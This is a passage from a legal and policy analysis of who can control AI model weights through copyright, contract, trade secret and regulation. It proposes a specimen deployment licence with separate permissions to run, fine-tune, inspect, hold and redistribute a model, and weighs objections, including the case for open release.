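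A developer might instead claim copyright in its selection of training data. Henderson and Lemley think that taking nearly everything available on the internet involves too little creativity to qualify, and that the weights seldom resemble any particular work in the data closely enough to count as derived from it. A developer could also train a model to memorise text the developer owns and then claim that the weights contain a protected work. But authors suing AI companies make much the same claim about their own books, so few developers would want to help establish it. The software that runs the weights is probably protected, but users can switch to other software.

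Outputs are an even weaker basis for a copyright claim, because most large providers disclaim ownership of what their models produce or assign any rights to the user. They would therefore struggle to argue that someone who trains a rival model on those outputs has infringed their copyright.

When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no court had directly decided who, if anyone, owns copyright in a model's weights. The nearest ruling is from the Beijing Intellectual Property Court, which on 31 March 2025 decided a dispute over a special-effects model belonging to Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The court protected the model under unfair competition law but not under copyright, according to National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025). Wininger reports that the defendant had directly used the model's architecture and parameters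 without permission. In September 2025 China's Supreme People's Court included a case about model weights in its list of typical unfair competition cases, which it publishes to make rulings more consistent (China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*).

The Beijing ruling supports Henderson and Lemley on copyright but weakens the idea that a developer without copyright has no remedy against a stranger. The remedy protects a company only from competitors, and a hospital that fine-tunes its own copy is not competing with anyone. American courts might reject a similar claim. Henderson and Lemley note that federal copyright law displaces state claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, including some for unfair competition.

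European courts have considered whether a model's weights contain copies of other people's works. In November 2025 London's High Court held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image model, were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, while a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had reproduced song lyrics by memorising them (The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*). The London case was on appeal by February 2026 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases*, 2026). Neither ruling gives a developer copyright in its own model, and if the Munich court is right, the rights in the memorised lyrics belong to the songwriters.

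### What a contract can forbid

A provider without copyright can still rely on contract if the customer agreed to one. Henderson and Lemley explain that American courts generally enforce terms that a user clicked to accept, but generally not terms that are only posted on a website. A notice beside a sign-in button, such as ChatGPT's, falls somewhere in between. If a hospital negotiates and signs an agreement, there is much less doubt that the terms bind it.

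Even a valid contract may conflict with federal copyright law if it recreates a right that Congress chose not to grant. Courts disagree about when this happens. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a ban on commercial use of a database that copyright didn't protect, reasoning that a contract binds only the people who make it. In 2022 another appeals court rejected an attempt by the lyrics website Genius to use its terms to stop Google from copying lyrics that Genius didn't own.

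Henderson and Lemley expect bans on using a model's outputs to train a competitor to be the most vulnerable AI terms, because they restrict copying and also suppress competition. They expect limits on harmful uses to have a better chance, because these serve a purpose other than controlling copies. A rule against recommending drug doses is a limit on use, but rules against copying or fine-tuning a model closely resemble copyright's rights to reproduce and adapt a work. The rules needed to keep the permissions separate may therefore be among the hardest to enforce, at least when the provider imposes them through standard terms.

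Computer crime law probably doesn't prohibit fine-tuning a copy of a model that one lawfully holds, though stealing the weights from a provider's server could still be a crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who may lawfully enter a computer system don't break the main federal hacking statute merely by misusing what they find there. Henderson and Lemley apply this to someone who receives a model's weights and removes its content filter. The provider has already handed over the whole model, so there is no restricted part left to break into.

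Developers also have little experience enforcing their terms. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sought damages or an injunction for a breach, despite many public examples of misuse. Meta sent takedown notices to websites hosting unauthorised copies of its first Llama model, but gave up as copies multiplied and recipients contested the notices. A provider that sues risks a ruling that its terms are invalid, and companies that trained their models on other people's websites may not want courts to enforce website terms more strictly.

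### When a contract works like property

McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, gives contracts a much larger role. McCabe, a former chief intellectual property counsel at the outsourcing company Genpact, agrees that copyright doesn't cover weights but argues that companies have obtained similar control through their agreements. These agreements describe the model as a service, so customers don't gain ownership by using it. They define the customer's output narrowly, assign improvements to the provider and reserve every right they don't mention. They also forbid customers to extract the model or train competitors on its outputs. Together, these clauses let the provider keep everything the model learns from its customers, even though no statute makes that learning the provider's property. McCabe calls the result *contractual derivatives*.

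In McCabe's main example, a bank licenses a fraud-detection model and improves it with its own transaction records and corrections. The contract gives the vendor all "derivatives and improvements", and when the contract ends, the vendor sells the improved model to the bank's competitors. A hospital that fine-tuned a hosted model on its discharge letters could likewise lose access to the trained version while the provider kept benefiting from it.

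Henderson and Lemley say the terms may not bind anyone, but they and McCabe mostly describe different situations. The bank's vendor has the weights on its own machines, so it rarely needs a court to keep them from the bank. Henderson and Lemley mainly discuss weights and outputs that have already left the provider, which can then do little without a court. McCabe probably attributes too much to the clauses. If a judge struck out the clause on improvements, the vendor could no longer rely on it in court, but the bank still wouldn't have a copy of the model. The evidence is also limited, since McCabe relies on standard agreements, professional experience and a stylised example rather than on decided cases about AI.

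McCabe wants courts to ask three questions about such clauses rather than strike them out automatically: whether the contract gives the provider exclusive control over learning that intellectual property law leaves unprotected, whether the customer could see and value what it was giving up, and whether enforcement would undermine copyright's exclusion of systems and processes. A provider would do better on the second question if its contract named the hospital's trained version and stated who may use it, for how long and for whose benefit.

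The hospital also needs to enforce the provider's promises, but it is at a disadvantage. If the provider promises not to reuse what the model learned from the discharge letters, the hospital can't inspect the provider's other models to check. Even if it stops sending new data, it can't withdraw what the provider has already used.

### Copies that reach someone else

Suppose a hospital with a confidential copy of a closed model gives the weights to a clinic, and the clinic passes them to a start-up. The model's provider can sue the hospital for breaking its promise, but the clinic and the start-up never promised the provider anything. Henderson and Lemley note that courts have occasionally let restrictions bind later holders of a particular object or piece of software, but courts dislike doing so, and there may be no property right in weights for a restriction to attach to.

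McCabe notes that trade secret law covers functional information, which copyright doesn't, if the information is valuable because it is secret and the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights that a provider shares with 20 hospitals under strict confidentiality could qualify. The provider could then sue the clinic or the start-up if it knew, or should have known, that the weights came from a breach of confidence. But this protection weakens quickly once someone posts the weights online, because they are no longer secret. The law also allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly.

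A developer that releases a model's weights publicly gives up secrecy and usually invites people to share the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 425 had an explicit licence, but only 106 had an acceptable-use policy. More than 60% used permissive licences, which grant broad rights to use, change and redistribute the model.

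Alibaba's Qwen models show how these documents can conflict. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues found that neither the models' download pages nor their licences mentioned it. Most Qwen models come with the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants broad rights and leaves little room for further restrictions. A hospital that downloads Qwen3-32B could reasonably think it has agreed only to the licence. Users also re-upload models with the licence changed or missing, so the next recipient may not see the original licence either.

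California's AI Transparency Act, as Henderson and Lemley describe it, requires some providers to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the system's ability to label AI-generated content. Revocation can't by itself stop the customer from running a copy on their own machines, and the provider doesn't have to act until it learns of the change.

Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures should decide which uses of AI to restrict, rather than companies through their terms. A statute could bind the start-up without its agreement, but enforcing the statute would still require finding the start-up's copy of the model.

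## A public deployment licence with separate permissions

A public licence can bind people who never signed a contract with the provider, such as a start-up that receives a leaked copy. No government appears to issue a licence with separate permissions for running, fine-tuning and holding a model, although some public rules apply specifically to one of these acts.

### What public rules already separate

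In the United States, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, creating a review of new frontier models. A developer may give the government 30 days with a model before sharing it with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. An earlier proposal allowed 90 days. Public release usually comes after the partner stage, so the whole delay can exceed 30 days, according to *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a guide by the law firm Fenwick.

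The review rests on the president's power to direct federal agencies, and no statute obliges developers to take part. Fenwick notes that the order bars officials from turning the review into a mandatory licence. But the government is a major customer of many of these companies, which makes refusal risky. The administration has also used compulsion elsewhere, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…*, treats the arrangement as licensing in practice, though not in name.

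Little about the review is public beyond the order itself. Classified tests determine which models count as "covered frontier models", a term the order leaves undefined. The White House announced in August that the framework was finished but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner. Large companies had seen a preview, but open-source developers were mostly left out (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). From what is known, the review separates recipients, since the government, the partners and the public get the model in turn. Nothing published shows that it also separates what each of them may do with the model.

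The UK has no law on frontier models, so its AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on developers' cooperation to test them. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published by the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in this arrangement. Three of them are that no statute gives the state access to models, nobody has the power to halt a deployment, and the safeguards for irreversible releases are insufficient. In Hohfeld's terms, AISI has a privilege of testing whatever a developer hands over. Statutory access would give the state a claim and developers a duty to hand the model over.

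The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law on 6 December. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that he fears a legal duty to test models before release would cost Britain its access to the best ones. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, says Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. His argument is strong for hosted models, because a provider that refused the terms would lose British customers, but weaker for early access to unreleased models, where a foreign developer has less to lose by refusing.

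Under the European Union's AI Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider, with duties that include documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. For most models, the modifier's duties then cover only the modification.

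Few hospitals will come near this threshold. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. For full-parameter training of the same model, computing grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so a customer would cross the threshold at about 12 trillion. A hospital that makes three passes through two million tokens of discharge letters uses six million, or one two-millionth of the threshold. The rule sensibly spares small users from heavy paperwork, but computing is a poor measure of danger, since researchers removed ChatGPT's guardrails with less than a dollar's worth of fine-tuning.

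American export law briefly had a separate rule for weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not those of published models. The government never enforced the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, formally rescinds it. The bureau can still require a licence for a particular company's exports by notifying that company.

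The new rule is mainly about chips. Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains which companies this group includes. Exporters now also need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere that will give those companies a significant amount of computing remotely. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. It therefore treats holding a chip and using one remotely as separate activities, and takes account of what the computing is for.

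Such distinctions are easier to enforce for chips than for weights, because anyone who has the weights can copy them and send them as a file. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after developers lose control of published weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chip supply is an obvious candidate for such a chokepoint.

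### A specimen licence

This licence is an illustration, not the text of any existing or proposed law. A national regulator would issue it to the provider of a closed model, for one version of that model. An attached schedule would list the permissions, each with its own holder. The private contract would still set the price, but the provider could not waive the public conditions.

| Permission | Holder | Scope | Measure | Conditions | Remedy for a breach |
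|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted inference | A named organisation | Listed purposes | Tokens a month, and a guaranteed rate at busy hours | The holder keeps logs that an auditor can read | Block the key or purpose concerned |
| Hosted fine-tuning | A named organisation | Training on listed data, on the provider's machines | Training jobs and tokens | The provider screens the data and tests the result before use | Stop training, then isolate or delete the trained version |
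| Fine-tuning one's own copy | An organisation that also has possession | Listed purposes | Number of altered versions | The holder reports and tests each version | Fine the holder, or remove the copy |
| Weight inspection | An accredited evaluator | Study and test training on the provider's machines | Days of access | Confidentiality, except for reports to the regulator | End access; confidentiality continues |
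| Weight possession | A named organisation | Named machines | Number of copies, including backups | Security audits, and encryption where it is available | Withhold the key, or remove the copies |
| Weight redistribution | The developer or a named distributor | Named recipients, or the public | Number of recipients, if limited | A risk assessment before release | Fines and takedowns; no reliable recall |

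Some terms would apply to every row:

1. If the regulator suspends one permission, the others continue unless the same breach makes them dangerous too.
2. The provider must keep the named version available for the whole term, or give six months' notice and help the holder test a replacement.
3. The regulator decides applications within 30 days and reviews any suspension within 14. It gives written reasons, and the holder can appeal to a court.
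4. An application for possession goes through the same assessment as one to run and alter the model without supervision, even if the holder asks only to run it.

The second term is included because rights to the same river in Chile often didn't specify what their holders owed each other. The fourth is included because listing possession in a separate row doesn't separate it from running and fine-tuning. If the weights are encrypted and the provider controls the key, the holder has no usable copy, so the regulator can treat the application more leniently.

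### Three holders

The hospital from the earlier examples would hold the first two permissions, to run and to fine-tune the model, but would never receive the weights. It could use 50 million tokens a month to summarise patient files, with a guaranteed 13,300 tokens a minute between eight and nine in the morning. The billing department would need a new purpose added to the first permission before it could draft letters to insurers. The hospital could also have the provider train a LoRA adapter on its discharge letters, but not on psychiatric notes.

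A public evaluator would hold a permission to inspect. Suppose she has 20 days on the provider's machines to study the weights and retrain a test copy. A bare privilege would not be enough, because the provider could end the visit if it disliked her early findings, so the licence has to give her a claim to the full 20 days. If the provider refused her entry, the regulator could withhold permission to release the next version. She would owe the provider confidentiality, but could report a serious danger to the regulator.

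This gives the state what the committee found missing in Britain, but Reynolds's worry applies most to this part of the licence, because a foreign developer might prefer to skip the British market. A government could reduce the risk by accepting an inspection that a trusted foreign institute had already carried out, though it would then have to rely on that institute.

The third holder is a ministry that handles secret documents and so needs a model on servers with no internet connection. Its permission to hold the model would name two machines and allow two copies, one in use and one as a backup. It would also be allowed to run the model, but not to fine-tune it. The provider could not switch the model off from outside, which is much of the reason for having an isolated copy.

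The ministry is the hardest of the three to police. If its staff fine-tuned a readable copy, no log would reach the provider, and the regulator would find out only from an audit or an employee. The regulator might also be reluctant to punish another part of the same government. An auditor who answers to parliament would be more independent, though she would need clearance to enter the building. Encrypting the weights would help, but the ministry would then depend on the provider for each new key.

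### A breach of the fine-tuning terms

Suppose the hospital's data team uploads 5,000 letters, averaging 400 tokens each, and 400 of the letters are misfiled psychiatric notes. The provider's screening misses them. The surgical wards, which request 80 of the hospital's 200 summaries a day, start using the trained version. A week later, a spot check finds the notes.

The provider stops all new training for the hospital and reports the breach to the regulator. It also stops sending requests to the trained version, since a summary might show parts of the psychiatric notes to a doctor with no right to see them. The 80 requests a day go to the original model instead. At 8,000 tokens each, they still use 640,000 tokens a day, so the hospital stays within its quota.

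| | During the investigation | If the regulator confirms the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the original model | Continues | Continues |
| New training | Stops | Resumes once the hospital has corrected its data checks |
| The trained version | Answers no requests; the provider keeps it sealed | The provider deletes it after the time for appeal |
| Surgical wards | Use the original model | Move to a retrained version |
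| Summaries already written | Stay in patients' files | The hospital checks them for material from the notes |

The provider keeps the trained version at first because it is evidence, and because the regulator might find that the notes were permitted. Once the regulator confirms the breach, the provider deletes the whole adapter and trains another on the remaining 4,600 letters. Deleting only the 400 notes from the training data would not be enough, because training has spread their influence across the adapter's numbers and no dependable method exists for removing it. Retraining takes little compute, since three passes through the letters' 1.84 million tokens come to 5.52 million. Testing the new version on the wards would take far more work.

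If the adapter had learned the surgeons' abbreviations, the surgical wards might get worse summaries from the original model for a few weeks. The hospital should therefore have to test the original model as a fallback before it lets any ward rely on a fine-tuned version.

Letting the doctors keep their access also gives the hospital less reason to comply, so a fine has to make up for this. The fine should be smaller for an honest filing error than for a deliberate breach, but the hospital has to remove the trained version in either case, because the risk to patients is the same.

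Had the hospital held readable weights, nobody outside the building could have confirmed that the data team had stopped training or deleted the adapter.

### Objections to the bundle

Some legal theorists would object to the licence's starting point. James Penner argued in *The "Bundle of Rights" Picture of Property* (1996) that the bundle is a slogan which explains little about property. For Penner, property is a single right to determine how a thing is used, and everyone else has a duty to respect that right by keeping off the thing. *The Idea of Property in Law* (1997) illustrates this with a car park. A person walking through it has a duty not to damage the cars, but doesn't need to know who owns them or what arrangements the owners have made. That duty stays the same if an owner sells one of the cars.

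This is persuasive about cars, and it exposes a weakness in any licence for weights. A passer-by can see a car and keep off it, but someone who comes across a file of weights can't tell from the file whether the person offering it had permission to share it, and copying it leaves the original untouched. But this is also a reason why a simple duty to keep off isn't enough for weights. The specimen licence claims only to regulate particular acts, not to define ownership of a model, so Penner could be right about property without the licence being wrong. His emphasis on the unity of ownership is most useful as a warning about possession, because whoever holds the weights has practical control over nearly everything else.

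Thomas Merrill and Henry Smith make a related criticism in *What Happened to Property in Law and Economics?* (2001). They think the bundle view makes property look like a set of contracts between particular people, and so overlooks that property also binds strangers. Those strangers have to find out what binds them, and the more unusual the rights are, the harder this is.

Merrill and Smith's earlier article *Optimal Standardization in the Law of Property* (2000) uses wristwatches as an example. If one owner could sell a property right to use her watch on Mondays only, anyone buying any second-hand watch would have to check whether someone else owned the right to use it on Mondays. The seller and buyer of the Monday right would consider their own costs but not the extra checking they caused for everyone else in the market. They use this example to explain why the law limits property to a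 short list of standard forms but lets people put almost anything into a contract.

A licence with separate permissions could easily create AI's equivalent of Monday rights. If a regulator either grants or refuses each of six permissions, there are 2⁶, or 64, possible combinations. If it can refuse each permission or grant it in one of ten custom versions, there are 11⁶, or about 1.8 million. A cloud company asked to host a hospital's model would then need a lawyer to read the licence.

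The specimen licence deals with this by fixing the six forms and letting only the entries vary, such as the number of tokens or the name of a machine. A public register would show which permissions an organisation held, without revealing security details. But fixed forms are rigid, and hospitals that train a shared model by federated learning, for example, don't fit neatly into any row. Merrill and Smith would leave it to legislatures to add forms, as Colorado's did for kayaking courses, which fitted neither an ordinary diversion nor a minimum flow.

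### Too many people who can refuse

Michael Heller's *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998) examines why many shops in Moscow stood empty after the end of communism while traders sold goods from metal kiosks on the pavement outside. One reason was that different bodies held different rights in each shop, such as the right to sell it, collect the rent or decide who occupied it, and each body could block the others. Heller called this an *anticommons*. A resource may go unused when too many people can exclude one another from it, whereas a commons may be overused because nobody can exclude anyone.

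An AI project might meet the same obstacle. Suppose a hospital needs the agreement of the model's provider, the regulator, a cloud company, a health ministry, a body that oversees patient records, and the supplier of an adapter. If each has an independent 90% chance of agreeing, there is a 0.9⁶, or about 53%, chance that all six will. These figures are invented, and real negotiators can offer one another money or change the plan, but negotiating could still take so long that the hospital gives up.

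But Heller's warning is about rights to exclude, and most of the specimen's permissions contain none. A hospital with permission to fine-tune a model can't stop a clinic from fine-tuning the same model. Because weights are nonrival, a thousand holders could have the same permission without needing each other's consent. The danger is that those who grant the permissions could block or delay applicants, so one regulator should handle all six, with a deadline for deciding each application.

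The same danger arises when people build on one another's work. If a hospital trains an adapter, a university improves it and a company adds another, each might claim a veto over the combined version. The licence could reduce this risk by requiring anyone who redistributes an adapter to state in advance what later users may do with it.

Evidence from medicine suggests that such blockages are less common than the theory implies. Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg warned in 1998 that patents on research tools could hold back new drugs. When John Walsh, Ashish Arora and Wesley Cohen interviewed people in the industry a few years later, they found that patents had stopped few worthwhile projects. Researchers took licences, worked around the patents or ignored them. But ignoring a public licence would defeat its purpose, so that part of the evidence offers little reassurance here.

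### Power over access

Whoever grants permissions can also use them as leverage. In a House of Lords debate, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), one speaker warned against letting the largest AI companies gain the power to throttle smaller innovators. The debate also raised the concern that big companies would lobby for regulations that burdened their competitors. The secrecy of the American framework gives that concern some support, since a small developer can't prepare for tests it has never seen.

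Governments can misuse the power too. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee, citing recent US restrictions, warned in July 2026 that foreign powers could take away British researchers' access to important technologies. A British licence would not protect a hospital if the US government ordered its AI provider to cut off access.

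Separate permissions could make this problem worse. A government might hesitate to cut a hospital off from AI, because patients would suffer and newspapers would report it. Suspending only the hospital's permission to fine-tune would attract much less attention. Separate permissions let doctors keep using a model after a data team's mistake, but they also let an official punish a hospital whose director has criticised the minister with less risk of public notice.

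Written reasons and appeals would help, and so would a rule that the regulator may suspend a permission only when its holder breaches the listed conditions. But courts are slow, and a hospital can be reluctant to sue the body that will decide its next application. *Guardrails for growth* argues that a government accountable to Parliament should decide what risk is acceptable, which is better than leaving the decision to companies alone. A central register would also create a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers, and a list of everyone who holds a copy of a powerful model would help thieves find one.

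Only a usable copy of the model fully protects users against losing access. This is a good argument for letting organisations that provide essential services hold a copy, and an even better argument for releasing the model openly.

### Publishing weights as speech

In the United States, requiring a licence to publish weights might violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of a *prior restraint*, a rule that requires people to get official permission before speaking.

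The nearest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999, a federal appeals court panel ruled for Bernstein, holding that source code can be speech, because programmers use it to express ideas to one another, and that the licensing scheme gave officials too much discretion. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before any final decision. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but accepted that the government may have more room to regulate what code does.

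Unlike source code, weights can't be read by people. Even so, a researcher who publishes them so that others can study them has at least a plausible speech claim. Henderson and Lemley argue against copyright on the ground that no human chose the individual numbers, but this doesn't necessarily defeat a speech claim, because copyright and free-speech law apply different tests. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated the creation and dissemination of information as speech, though the case concerned pharmacies' records of what doctors prescribed, which aren't creative works.

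Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but thinks any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections anyway. A model for these protections is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for approving films. It required the censor to decide quickly and to go to court itself to defend a ban, and it required that court to rule promptly. The specimen licence meets the first requirement but leaves the holder to appeal a refusal. For redistribution in the United States, it should instead require the regulator to seek a court order within, say, 14 days of refusing permission to publish.

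Separate permissions reduce the constitutional problem. A rule about whether a hospital may use a hosted model to recommend drug doses regulates a medical service, much as existing rules regulate medical devices. A rule about publishing weights restricts what someone may tell the public. If a single permission contained both rules and a court struck it down, the dosing rule would be lost too, whereas it would have a good chance of surviving as a separate permission.

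### The case for open release

Many supporters of open models would object to the whole scheme, and their case is strong. One person's use of a model's weights leaves no less for anyone else, so a regulator can't cite scarcity as a water official can, and must justify each refusal by showing that it would prevent a harm.

Open release also protects users from anyone who controls access to the model. A hospital with its own copy doesn't have to worry that the provider will retire the version it has tested, raise the price or cut off access on a foreign government's order. The hospital can keep its records in the building and continue producing summaries even if the provider goes bankrupt.

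Moez Draief, of the open-source AI company Mozilla.ai, told a House of Lords committee that openness lets many people examine a technology, test it in different settings and fix the problems they find, according to evidence published by the UK Parliament. He thought that relying on a few engineers in one part of the world to define safety would leave fewer chances to uncover problems. Thousands of researchers with their own copies will think of dangers that an evaluator with 20 days at the provider's offices has not considered, and they can publish embarrassing results without anyone's approval.

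People also use open models to build things that no regulator would have thought to permit. Users had published more than 150,000 derivatives of Qwen by August 2026. Reviewing them at one working day each would have taken one official about 680 years, at 220 working days a year. Most are probably of little value, but nobody could have picked out the valuable ones in advance.

Finally, a national licence may not prevent the harm it targets. The UK committee notes that most leading models, open and closed, come from companies in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. A British rule might stop a British university from publishing a model while criminals downloaded a better one from abroad. Moonshot's decision to weaken K3.1 Pro's hacking ability had a similarly limited effect, since DeepSeek's rival model scored higher.

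These arguments are decisive for a model that adds little to what people can already download. Requiring a licence for it would burden honest users and hardly inconvenience anyone else. The specimen licence should therefore exempt any model that is no more capable than an already public one in the respects that worry the regulator. Neither Qwen3-32B nor a hospital's adapter for it would need a licence, although privacy and medical law would still apply.

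The arguments are weaker for the first release of a model with a dangerous new ability. Scrutiny finds flaws, but a developer can't repair copies that other people hold, and a user who prefers the flaw will keep it. Independence from the provider is as valuable to a criminal as to a hospital. The point about foreign models is also much weaker, because users have no public equivalent to switch to. Here the regulator can gain by waiting while hosted access and inspection give it evidence about what the model can do.

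The exemption would make that waiting temporary. Once a comparable model became public anywhere, there would be no reason to withhold the first, and the regulator would have to let the developer release it. One careless release abroad could therefore undo years of restraint, and developers would have an incentive to exaggerate what existing open models can do. The regulator would need its own tests to check such claims. It would also have to publish enough about those tests for a small developer to know, before paying for training, whether its model was likely to need a licence.
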